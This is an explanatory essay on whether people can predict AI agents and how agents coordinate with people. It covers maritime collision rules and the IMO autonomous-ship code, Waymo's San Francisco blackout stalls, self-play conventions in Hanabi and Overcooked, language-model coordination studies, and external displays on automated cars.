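Records are a clearer advantage. Investigators of the *Andrea Doria* collision had to do without Carstens's plot. An AI agent can store everything it took in and every forecast it made, so investigators can check directly whether it mispredicted someone. But its developers may make it forget, for instance to protect privacy. Conitzer gives the example of a car that takes over when its driver makes a serious error and keeps no record of it. Suppose half of all drivers make one such error and the other half make two. Among 200 drivers, only 100 of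 the 300 interventions involve the better drivers. On that count, the car should put the chance that its driver is one of the better ones at a third, though some philosophers would put it at a half. If the car kept a record, it could tell from a second error that its driver was one of the worse ones.

AI agents can also be corrected faster than people. Waymo had updated the software in its whole fleet by the middle of January 2024, about a month after the two collisions. Governments took from 1948 to 1972 to arrive at a full rule for ships that detect each other by radar, and officers then had to learn it. But people can learn to predict an agent only if it stays much the same. In the guessing game against students, with a target of half the average, Alekseenko and colleagues found that a small Llama model guessed 47 on average, a larger one 28, the largest of that group 21 and Llama 4 Maverick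 2. A person who had learned to play against one of them would have had to start again with the next.

AI agents can also act too fast for anyone to correct a clash. Two ships whose turns cancelled out at long range had several minutes to notice. Conitzer's slides describe the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when high-frequency trading programs traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. Those programs were simpler than today's AI agents, and many of their trades were with other programs. When people and AI agents interact, the exchange may be over before a person can spot a misprediction and correct it.

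### Whether talking removes the problem

Unlike a ship's officer watching a radar echo in fog, people can ask an agent that uses language what it is going to do. It will answer, so it might seem that they don't need to predict its behavior.

The students in the guessing game would have gained from asking the models, since both gave the number 50 and a reason for it. But a model's answer may depend on how the question is worded. Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote their prompt with synonyms, without changing the game. Against students, with a target of two thirds, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22 to 34, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely moved, from 16 to 17. In another game, Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 3 to 18. If someone asks an agent about its plans in one set of words and it then acts on instructions in another, its answer may be a poor forecast of what it does.

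An agent's answers can also give people the wrong expectations, as correct answers did in Vafa's study. A longer conversation gives people more answers from which to form wrong expectations, but also more chances to see the agent fail. In the survey, a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change people's minds.

It also matters whether the two sides want the same thing. In one of the games that Shapira and colleagues used, a seller knows whether a product is good and sends the buyer a message about it. The seller profits from every sale, so in a single round a sensible buyer ignores the message. Over 20 rounds, the buyer can compare the messages with the products that arrived, and the messages begin to be informative. Officers on two ships both wanted to avoid a collision, but an agent that bargains for somebody else may have good reason to hide what it will do.

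In these games, a person and a model also exchanged written messages, which the forecasting models could read. The versions with further training, the kind people normally talk to, still forecast the person less well than the versions without it. The study did not compare games with and without messages, so it cannot show how much the messages helped.

In the driving experiment, messages raised turn-taking from about 5 to 25 per cent of rounds among drivers without assistance. Those drivers had to settle who would give way, and they sent at least one message 42 per cent of the time. Drivers with automatic steering could send the same two messages for free, but did so only 15 per cent of the time. They were also going so fast that the other car had often passed before a message could arrive. The officers in the VHF-assisted collisions talked and still misunderstood each other, whereas the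 drivers with automatic steering mostly did not talk.

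## The proposal that AI agents follow fixed rules or keep apart from people

If people predict AI agents badly and talking only partly helps, developers could make the agents easier to predict. An agent that always obeys the written rule will do what anyone who knows the rule expects, however it works inside. People don't need to predict an agent that keeps to a lane separate from them, because they never meet it. In both cases, people could go on acting as they already do.

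Experience at sea gives the proposal some support. The 1889 conference required the ship with right of way to keep its speed so that others could rely on it, and one-way lanes reduced collisions in fog. A program also won't take risks to keep to a schedule, or take more risks after many near misses.

But a lot depends on which rule the agent follows. Kemp's simulator results allow a rough check. Suppose a program steers one ship and always turns it to starboard, while one of his twelve subjects steers the other. As in Kemp's count, the ships clash if one turns to port and the other to starboard.

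| Ships would pass starboard-to-starboard at | Clashes between two of Kemp's subjects | Clashes between a subject and the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (end on) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 miles | 30% | 17% |
| 1 mile | 55% | 50% |
| 1.5 miles | 27% | 50% |
| 2 miles | 5% | 25% |

The program does better than a second person at half a mile and much worse at a mile and a half, although its rule is only four words long. A program that held its course whenever the ships would pass clear would never clash by this count. The meeting rule also requires this, but the program would need a number to define "clear".

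### Turning the collision regulations into a program

A simple program for avoiding collisions could work like this:

1. It tracks the other ship and works out the closest point of approach, R × sin θ, as an officer does from a plot. The ships reach it after a time of R × cos θ ÷ W, where W is their relative speed.
2. It treats the encounter as risky if that distance is below a limit D and that time is below a limit T.
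3. It classifies the encounter as meeting, crossing or overtaking, using each ship's bearing from the other's bow.
4. It takes the role that the rules give it, which is either to hold on or to give way.
5. If it has to give way, it looks for a turn of at least A degrees that brings the closest point of approach back above D for every ship nearby.

The regulations give only one exact number here, the 22½ degrees behind the beam that defines overtaking. The programmer has to choose values for D (a "safe distance"), T ("ample time") and A (a turn "readily apparent" to the other ship), and decide how close to opposite two courses must be to count as "nearly" end on.

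A program can also learn the rules by training. Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated supply ship. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score here balanced keeping to the planned path against avoiding collisions. They tested the network in traffic reconstructed from ship-tracking records of a Norwegian fjord, with no wind, waves or currents.

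A score penalizes breaking a rule but does not make it impossible. If the program loses 2 points for turning late and 3 for leaving the path early, it will learn to turn late. So a trained agent may not obey the rules as perfectly as the proposal requires.

Meyer and colleagues also simplified the roles by having their ship give way in every encounter, because it was much smaller than the ships it met. They cited the rule that a ship under power keeps clear of one restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, although size alone does not make a ship restricted.

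An agent that always gives way can cancel out another ship's attempt to avoid it, because the other officer may have a duty to give way too. Suppose two 10-knot ships are crossing at right angles, five miles apart and on a collision course. The agent has the other ship on its port side, so under the crossing rule it should hold its course while the other ship passes behind it. Instead, the agent turns 30 degrees to port to pass behind the other ship, which turns 30 degrees to starboard to pass behind the agent. They are still on a collision course, and they now have about 15 minutes left instead of 21.

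### Ample time and safe distance

Governments could choose and publish values for D, T and A. But no single value of D suits all waters, as Kemp's traffic figures for the Dover Strait show. If his 24 ships moved at random, a program with D set at one mile would find a new ship on a risky course about twice an hour. At two miles, it would find one about four times an hour. At 0.3 miles, the distance at which the *Diamant*'s officers expected to pass the *Northern Merchant*, it would find one about every one and three-quarter hours. A limit that is sensible in mid-ocean would keep a ship in the Strait turning for much of its passage.

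The right value of T depends partly on how long the other ship's officer will wait. Suppose two 15-knot ships are crossing at right angles on a collision course, and the program has to give way. If T is ten minutes, the program starts its turn when the ships are 3½ miles apart, but the other officer may be used to ships that turn at six miles. The COLREGs allow him to act once it is apparent that the program's ship is not taking appropriate action, and he may conclude this just before the program turns. If he slows from 15 knots to 9 while the program turns 20 degrees to starboard to pass behind him, the ships are almost exactly back on a collision course, even though each can defend its action under the rules.

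In the title of a 2019 paper, Thomas Porathe, who studies the design of ships' bridges at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, asked whether autonomous ships need quantified rules or whether "the ordinary practice of seamen", a phrase from the regulations, is specific enough. Officers must also depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger, so following the regulations requires judging when to do so. Governments have discussed the legal difficulties in their safety committee for shipping since 2017, as Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues note in *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

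Publishing the three values would still have one clear advantage, because an officer could use them to work through the five steps above on paper. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, surveyed 100 studies and concluded that neural networks make it hard for remote operators and nearby seafarers to understand or predict a ship.

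### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships. IMO (2026) announced that the code would take effect on 1 July and stay voluntary for at least two years. Governments aim to adopt a mandatory version in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group ran out of time to plan the trial period between the two versions, so the committee postponed that work to its December 2026 session.

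Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, an autonomous navigation system should be able to act "in accordance with COLREG". It should make timely decisions to change course or speed, and its avoiding action should not lead to another situation with an intolerable risk. The section on avoiding collisions contains no distances, times or angles.

A program can meet the condition about new risks only if it correctly predicts what the other ship will do, because a turn that is safe while the other ship holds its course may be dangerous if that ship turns too. Even if strict rules make an agent's behavior easy for people to predict, the agent still has to predict what they will do.

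Because the code gives no numbers, two ships can also both follow it and behave differently. One may start to turn at six miles and another at three, so an officer who knows the code still can't predict when an approaching ship will turn. This freedom is deliberate. Panos Stavrakakis, a captain who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at a professional institute for marine engineers, argues in IMarEST's *MASS Code* that prescriptive rules can be a huge barrier to efficiency and safety. The port-helm rule of 1840 illustrates his concern, since it prescribed one manoeuvre for every risky encounter and made some of them worse.

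Under the code, every autonomous ship should also have a human master who can intervene. Whoever takes over should have "ample time" to do so, a term as hard to define here as it is in the COLREGs. A takeover in the middle of an encounter would replace the program with a person, and an officer on another ship might not notice. The ship should keep records of its automated decisions for at least 30 days, which should allow investigators to find out afterwards what happened.

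### Seafarers and rule-based advice

There is little evidence on how officers react to programs that follow the rules. Jirak, Van Rooy and Saroukanoff (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed seafarers and nautical students still images of close encounters. Participants decided what to do, then saw advice from a "maritime assistant", which the researchers had made correct every time. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 finished it, and about half of those were captains or watch officers.

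Most participants did not change their decision after seeing the advice. Their answers already generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to. They trusted the assistant moderately, and about as much in a crowded scene with four other ships, a fishing vessel and a buoy as in a simple encounter. Their ratings varied most on three statements, one of which was that the assistant's outputs were very predictable. So people who knew the rules disagreed about how predictable the advice was, even though it always fitted the rules.

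Participants also doubted whether the assistant could handle complex traffic in which one encounter leads to the next, and pointed out that faulty sensors could lead to wrong advice even if the rule was correct. The survey is weak evidence about autonomous ships, though, because the assistant advised participants about their own ship, and nobody had to predict what a program on another ship would do.

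### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

Road traffic has a much clearer rule. When a traffic signal loses power, drivers should treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everybody stops and then goes in turn. A power cut tested this rule on 20 December 2025, when it hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars follow the four-way-stop rule, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

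But the cars sometimes also sent a request to Waymo's remote staff to confirm that going ahead was the safest choice. Waymo had added this check as a precaution when it had few cars, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for replies added to the congestion.

A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 18 a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 25 a minute, 300 requests are waiting after an hour, and the next car to ask waits 15 minutes. The cars ran the same software, so the same dark signals produced the same request across the fleet, whereas human drivers would not all have needed advice from one office at once. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*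 (2025), which raised the risk of cars losing contact with staff altogether.

During the peak of the outage, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, not all of them at dark signals. Each stop met the regulator's definition of a car that cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo suspended the service that day and told the cars to pull over.

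When the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, questioned Waymo on 9 January 2026, a company representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the commission in comments of three events in which automated cars had directly affected the fire department's response, and said that the city's records could not give a complete picture. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

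The delays came from the check that Waymo had added to the four-way-stop rule, so the rule itself does not seem to have been the main problem. Koopman also told Fortune (2025) that automated cars generally stop when they are unsure. That is a fixed rule too. Someone who knew the software could have predicted the result, but the driver behind could not, because a taxi waiting for its turn looks the same as one waiting for an answer. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively".

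Autonomous ships could face a similar problem. Under the IMO code, a ship that can no longer operate within its approved limits should enter a predefined "fallback state". It should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it does, but that provision does not mention nearby ships.

### When everyone else departs from the rule

The main objection to strict rule-following is that people often depart from rules by tacit agreement, so an agent that keeps to them surprises everybody. In the English Channel, for example, fast ferries follow an unwritten rule that they keep clear of everybody else. An autonomous ship that followed Rule 19 in fog would take early action when it met one of these ferries. The ferry's officer would expect the ship to keep its course and speed while he steered around it, and their turns could cancel out.

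Speed in fog is another example. MAIB found that ships in the Dover Strait rarely slowed down in fog. Suppose an autonomous ship obeys the rule and slows to 6 knots in a lane where other ships make 15 knots and follow each other three miles apart. A ship will come up behind it every 20 minutes. Slowing down protects the autonomous ship from what lies ahead, but officers on other ships then have to overtake it in fog, which they would not otherwise have had to do.

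Defenders of strict rules can answer that unwritten customs and private arrangements also failed, as in the collisions of the *Diamant* and the *Chou Shan*. Strangers can look up a written rule but may never have heard of a local custom. Governments can also write a good custom into the rules, as they did with the preference for turning to starboard in fog.

Following fixed rules works best where the rule specifies both the role and the action, as the crossing rule does for the ship that must keep its course and speed. It works badly for speed in fog, where nearly everyone breaks the rule in the same way, and for an agent that is one among hundreds of human crews. Those crews could learn to expect stricter behaviour from autonomous ships, but only if they could recognise one, perhaps by a marker light. They would also need to hear about the ships' failures. Stanford CIS, a law school centre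 that studies the internet, published a commentary on the San Francisco power cut that urged Waymo to be much more forthcoming about its incidents.

### The price of a separate lane

Separation avoids the dispute about customs, but it takes up space. When ships move at random, the number of encounters is roughly proportional to the square of the number of ships, divided by the area. If 5 per cent of the ships in a stretch of water are autonomous, about 9.5 per cent of encounters are between an autonomous ship and a crewed one. Giving the autonomous ships 5 per cent of the area removes those mixed encounters, but the total number stays the same because the crewed ships have less room.

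In practice a lane has a minimum useful width. If the autonomous ships need a quarter of the area, total encounters rise by about 21 per cent, nearly all of them between crewed ships. Separation then reduces collisions only if a mixed encounter is more than about three times as dangerous as an ordinary one. Nobody has enough experience of mixed encounters to know whether they are that dangerous. The calculation leaves out the benefit of one-way lanes, but crewed ships can have that benefit without excluding autonomous ones.

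The IMO code leans towards mixing autonomous ships with conventional ones. Autonomous ships should have no privilege over other ships, and one of the code's aims is for all ships to "safely coexist". However, each autonomous ship should have defined limits on where and in what traffic it can operate, so a government can approve a ship for quiet waters only. These limits separate ships to some extent, but they restrict only the autonomous ones.

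AI agents that work in software can also be kept apart from people. An agent that writes programs can work on its own copy of the files, and a person can check the changes before they reach anyone else. But if the agent produces changes faster than people can check them, the changes pile up, as Waymo's requests did, or people approve them without looking properly.

Separate lanes also cannot prevent every encounter. Ships have to enter harbours, ferries have to cross the main traffic, and the master of an autonomous ship still has a duty to help people in distress, wherever they are. A self-driving taxi has to stop where its passengers are and make way for fire engines. People who rarely meet an agent get little practice at predicting it, so the encounters that remain may be more dangerous. An agent that bargains with people or answers their questions cannot be kept apart from them at all,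 because dealing with them is its whole job.

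## The proposal that AI agents act as people do

An agent that deals with people could instead behave as a person in its place would. Anyone who has driven, bargained or walked through a crowd has years of practice at predicting people, and could predict such an agent without learning anything new. Nobody would have to recognise it as a machine, find out which company built it or keep up with its software updates. It would also follow unwritten customs that a strict rule-follower would miss. For example, an autonomous ship that behaved like the crews around it would hold its course and let a fast ferry steer around it, as the ferry's officer expects.

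Wrong forecasts of what another party will do cause the most damage when both parties want the same thing. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, an agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes a perfect partner and tries for 8 points, but the pair gets 1 because the partner makes an ordinary mistake. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was why programs trained only against themselves could beat experts at Go but might make poor teammates.

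Copying people might also keep agents from reasoning their way to a bad result. In a game from Conitzer's slides, two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Each gets points equal to the lower quality. If the qualities match, each gets another 11, and if they differ, the agent with the lower quality gets another 22. Two agents that choose 100 get 111 each. But an agent that drops to 90 gets 112, so the other should drop to 80, and so on until both choose 0 and get 11 each. People rarely follow such reasoning to the end. Conitzer asks whether human limits like this one prevent disasters and whether designers should copy them, but leaves both questions open.

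### How private conventions form

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which a program plays every side of a game and adjusts itself to raise its score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a game with ten levers to show why this can produce bad partners. Two players each pull a lever without talking. If they pull the same one they score, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Training goes roughly like this:

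1. The program and its copy start by pulling levers at random.
2. At some point both pull lever 4 and score. The training makes lever 4 a little more likely next time, for both at once, because they are the same program.
3. The more often the copy pulls lever 4, the better lever 4 pays. Soon the program pulls nothing else and scores 1 every time.
4. Another team trains the same program from a different random start, and it settles on lever 7.
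5. The two programs meet and score nothing.

Two programs trained separately in this way match one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. Both could have earned 0.9 by choosing the tenth lever, which stands out like the single house on Schelling's map. Programs trained by self-play never choose it, because with a copy for a partner they can earn more from any other lever. A program that settles on lever 4 also has no reason to change during training, since it never meets a partner that prefers another lever.

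### Hanabi and Overcooked

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour or number so that their partners know what to play. Three wrong cards end the game. Self-play agents turned the hints into codes. One used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and an agent trained separately took the same hint to mean "play your second card". On average, these agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents trained separately.

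The remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each copy during training. When one copy hints at yellow, the other may see a hint at blue, so a code that relies on yellow doesn't work. Scores between separately trained agents rose to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also had to learn to predict which of their cards were playable.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 and 85 per cent of these games respectively, though Hu and colleagues let them keep their points. This self-play agent was a better one, which had scored 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself. So agents can work well with each other and still confuse people. The Other-Play agent did not play like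 an experienced person either, but its hints were easy to understand.

Carroll and colleagues had run a similar test the year before with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by making and delivering onion soup. They recorded pairs of people playing, trained a program to imitate them, and then trained an agent to play with that program. Other agents trained only with copies of themselves or in a small group of agents. Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. People scored higher with the agent trained on the imitator than with the others in three kitchens, and about as well as with the best of the others in the remaining two.

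That analysis leaves out 41 games. In many of them, people mostly got in the agent's way, perhaps to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over the self-play agent falls just short of statistical significance.

In one kitchen the cooks walk around a ring, and each can go clockwise or anticlockwise. Self-play agents usually kept to one direction for each part of the job and collided with the person until the person gave way. The agent trained with the imitator could lead or follow. People also learned, within a single game, where an inflexible agent would walk, and kept clear of it. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports another Overcooked experiment, in which people gradually took over more of the deliveries from an AI partner, although the joint score did not change. So people can learn a strange partner's habits, but what they learn may no longer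 apply if the agent changes.

### Copying people and suiting people

An agent that acts as a person would is not always the best partner for a person. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a program that imitated people tended to score higher than agents trained through self-play but lower than an agent trained to work with the imitator.

An agent that imitates people also copies their disagreements. Kemp's twelve subjects steered simulated ships past another ship to starboard. Suppose one agent copies a randomly chosen subject in each encounter, and another always takes the subjects' most common action. The table counts clashes as before.

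| Ships would pass starboard-to-starboard at | Clashes if the agent copies a random subject | Clashes if the agent takes the most common action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (end on) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 miles | 28% | 17% |
| 1 mile | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 miles | 25% | 25% |
| 2 miles | 4% | 0% |

Taking the most common action is never worse than always turning to starboard, and at the two longest distances it is better. At one mile it doesn't help, because the subjects split evenly and there was no usual action to copy. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, a 2023 study with 25 players, found a similar split in the ring-shaped kitchen, where people followed several different conventions. Only the agent that had trained with a range of conventions scored significantly higher than an expert human partner.

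Agents can learn to suit people without any human examples. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with many self-play partners of varying skill in a large range of computer-generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner. In two kitchens new to the agent, 73 people scored higher with it than with five other kinds of agent, and rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. This weakens the case for imitation, at least in a game where an agent can see everything its partner does.

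### Language models as partners

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human conventions without special training. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. On the Amsterdam questions, the models often matched each other as well as people had, but on the Nottingham questions people did clearly better. The models tended to pick central options, while people often relied on shared culture. Telling the models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to people closed the gap. However, the scores measure agreement within each group, so a high score doesn't prove that the models and people would have agreed with each other.

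In Hayler, Chirra and colleagues' *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), models invented conventions and assumed they were common. One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog. If her partner Bob names the animal correctly, they both gain 10 points, and if he names the wrong one, they both lose 10. Alice can switch on a lamp as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average, so it beats showing him the animal only if p is above 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that neither meaning was inherently preferable, but still decided that a lit lamp meant a cat. GPT-5.2 treated dog as the "natural convention". When the researchers added a written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently gave up the 5 points to show the animal.

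Tessera, Szecsenyi and Barker (2026) found a similar problem in a survival game. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, teams that mixed different models made more progress on basic tasks than teams using a single model, but coordinated worse.

To test agents with partners closer to humans, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025) trained Hanabi bots on more than 147,000 games that people had played online. In two-player games with these bots, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its prompt described the conventions the online players used. The best agent scored 21.04 and was trained without any human games. Its training method, Off-Belief Learning, teaches an agent to interpret a partner's moves as if the partner had been playing at random, so that it cannot read codes into them. An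 agent that only imitated the 1,858 two-player games in the public data scored 2.12. Imitators go wrong in situations their examples do not cover, and a game scored zero if the players lost all three lives.

Newer models have closed most of that gap. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had models write a program to play Hanabi, test it in games with copies of itself for up to two hours, and choose the version most likely to work with strangers. The table shows average scores with the bots trained on human games and with a bot that follows the first level of the online players' written conventions.

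| Agent | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows the written conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the written conventions | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network trained by self-play and guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra, which had the written conventions | 21.75 | 21.97 |

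The written conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by more than five points with the bot that follows them, but made no clear difference with the bots trained on human games. Dizdarević and colleagues give a likely reason. Online players mix and adapt their conventions within a game, so an agent that knows the written conventions still has to learn how people use them. Chirra and colleagues tested no human partners, and warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective real-world coordination with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study of Overcooked with 40 people, agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents.

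### Predictable and legible movement

For agents that move among people, "acting as people expect" can mean two things. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes a predictable path, which an observer expects if he already knows the goal, from a legible path, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

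Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups, which stand 60 cm ahead of its hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The predictable path is a straight line to the cup. After the hand has moved 20 cm forward, it is only 3.3 cm to the right, and the whole path would be just 1.6 cm longer if the hand went to the left-hand cup instead. If an observer's odds on a cup halve with each extra centimetre of path, he puts the chance that the hand is going to the right-hand cup at about 75 per cent.

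If the hand swings out until it is 10 cm to the right at the same point, the difference grows to 4.7 cm and the chance rises to about 96 per cent. This path is only 1.5 cm longer than the straight line. But someone who has just asked for the right-hand cup already knows the goal, and may wonder why the hand is swinging wide.

Robohub, a robotics site, compares this exaggeration to a principle of Disney animation. In tests with novice users, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that moderate exaggeration made a robot's intention clearer, while too much confused people and made them less confident that they knew the goal. The observer also has to be able to see the movement. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa write in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who sees everything, whereas a real person sees the robot from one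 place. An officer watching by radar can likewise miss a ship's small, efficient turn.

### When the agent perceives more than people do

The radar collisions suggest how an AI agent's resemblance to people could become dangerous. Suppose a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h detects a cyclist about to ride out from behind a parked lorry. The driver 15 metres behind cannot see the cyclist. The car has driven like any other until now, so he expects it to carry on, as a person who couldn't see the cyclist would. If the car brakes hard and he takes a second and a half to react, he travels 21 metres before he starts to brake, and hits the car. If he had seen the cyclist too, he could have braked at about the same time as the car.

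The more closely the car imitates a human driver, the more confidently the driver behind it will predict the wrong thing. If the car always drove oddly, he might at least have kept back. The car could keep acting like a person by ignoring the cyclist until a person would have noticed him, but then its better sensors would make no one safer.

People who favour human-like agents can reply that drivers already brake for things the car behind can't see, which is why a sensible driver leaves a longer gap. That gap helps less if the agent brakes this way more often than people do, because drivers set their gaps based on experience with human drivers.

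Supporters of the proposal can also argue that the agent's extra perception matters in few encounters. If, to use made-up numbers, acting like a person prevents one clash in every 1,000 ordinary encounters but causes one in every ten where the extra perception matters, it prevents more clashes than it causes as long as fewer than about one encounter in 100 is of the second kind. Nobody has measured these rates, and an agent with much better sensors would have more encounters of that kind.

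A better reply is that the agent can respond early and gently to what it perceives. If the car detects the cyclist from 50 metres away and slows at 2 metres per second every second, it stops in 48 metres. If the driver behind reacts after a second and a half and brakes at three times that rate, the gap between the cars shrinks by at most about 3.4 metres. The driver may be puzzled, but he has time to respond. The reply fails when the sensors detect the cyclist late.

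Developers have also tried to make driving systems more human-like through training. The method combines self-play with imitation, and the agent learns to minimise a sum:

(1 − λ) × (loss from poor results) + λ × (distance from human choices)

The weight λ ranges from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (pure imitation). In Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi tests with the small public set of human games, a mixture of the two scored 12.76, compared with 10.16 for self-play alone and 2.12 for imitation alone. They report that Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the approach to driving in 2024 and produced driving compatible with people's.

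This training handles private conventions better than it handles hidden cyclists. The human records come from drivers who could not see behind the lorry and so drove past it at normal speed. A penalty for departing from human choices therefore pushes the car to do the same, even when its sensors give it a reason to slow down. Developers can reduce the penalty when the car detects a danger, but the driver behind will still see it slow down on what looks like an open road.

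## The proposal that AI agents signal what they are, see and intend

The driver behind would not be puzzled if the car could show him why it was slowing. Radar made ships hard to predict because it gave each officer information that the other could not see. Supporters of signalling argue that an agent should share the information that only it has. The agent could then use everything its sensors detect, and the people around it would know its reasons.

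An agent can signal its identity (what it is), its perception (what it has detected) or its intention (what it will do next). Each signal addresses a different failure:

| Signal | Example on the road | What was missing at sea in fog | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A lamp that lights up while software is driving | Officers did not know whether the other ship had radar | How such an agent behaves |
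| Perception | A warning to the car behind that a cyclist is about to appear | Officers did not know whether the other ship had detected theirs | What the agent will do about it |
| Intention | The word "Braking" on the windscreen | Officers could not announce a turn | Whether the agent will carry it out, and whether it suits the other party |

### What a signal has to achieve

A signal creates shared perception only if the other party receives it, understands it, and knows that the sender knows it has arrived. A whistle blast between two ships in sight of each other came close to meeting all three conditions. A word on a car's windscreen usually falls further short. A pedestrian can read "Braking" and still not know whether the car has detected him or is stopping for someone else, which a human driver can make clear with a nod.

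An agent can safely signal that it will give way without confirmation that the signal was noticed, but it should not count on an unconfirmed warning. A pedestrian who misses a car's signal that it will stop waits a little longer than he needed to, while one who misses a signal that it will not stop may walk in front of it. The car does not need the endless exchange of confirmations that players in the electronic mail game would need, because it can watch whether the pedestrian stays on the kerb.

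### Displays for pedestrians

Most of the experiments test displays on the outside of automated cars. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that displays help pedestrians understand that a car will yield, particularly when it is moving slowly or its intention is hard to tell. Pedestrians differ in when they want the message. Some start looking at the windscreen when the car is about 25 metres away, and others want to know sooner.

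A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop if it slows by 3 metres per second every second. If it is stopping just short of a pedestrian, it is already braking when it is 25 metres away, but it is still doing 44 km/h and the pedestrian may not notice the change. A display is useful at that point. At 50 metres the car has not started to brake, so the display can only show that it plans to, and the car may have to drop that plan, for instance because a lorry behind is too close. An earlier signal gives people more time but is less reliable.

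Some signals cannot come early enough. In the earlier example, a car brakes for a cyclist hidden by a parked lorry, with another driver 15 metres behind. Both cars are doing 50 km/h and can brake equally hard. At that speed the gap between them is 1.1 seconds, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, so he needs a warning at least 0.4 seconds before the car in front brakes. If the sensors detect the cyclist in good time, the car can send the warning first. If they detect him only at the last moment, waiting 0.4 seconds to brake after the warning takes the car almost 6 metres closer to him.

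People also have to understand the signal. *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment with pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, told participants that an LED strip on the automated cars would blink as soon as a car intended to let them cross. People on a real street get no such instructions and might mistake the blinking for a fault.

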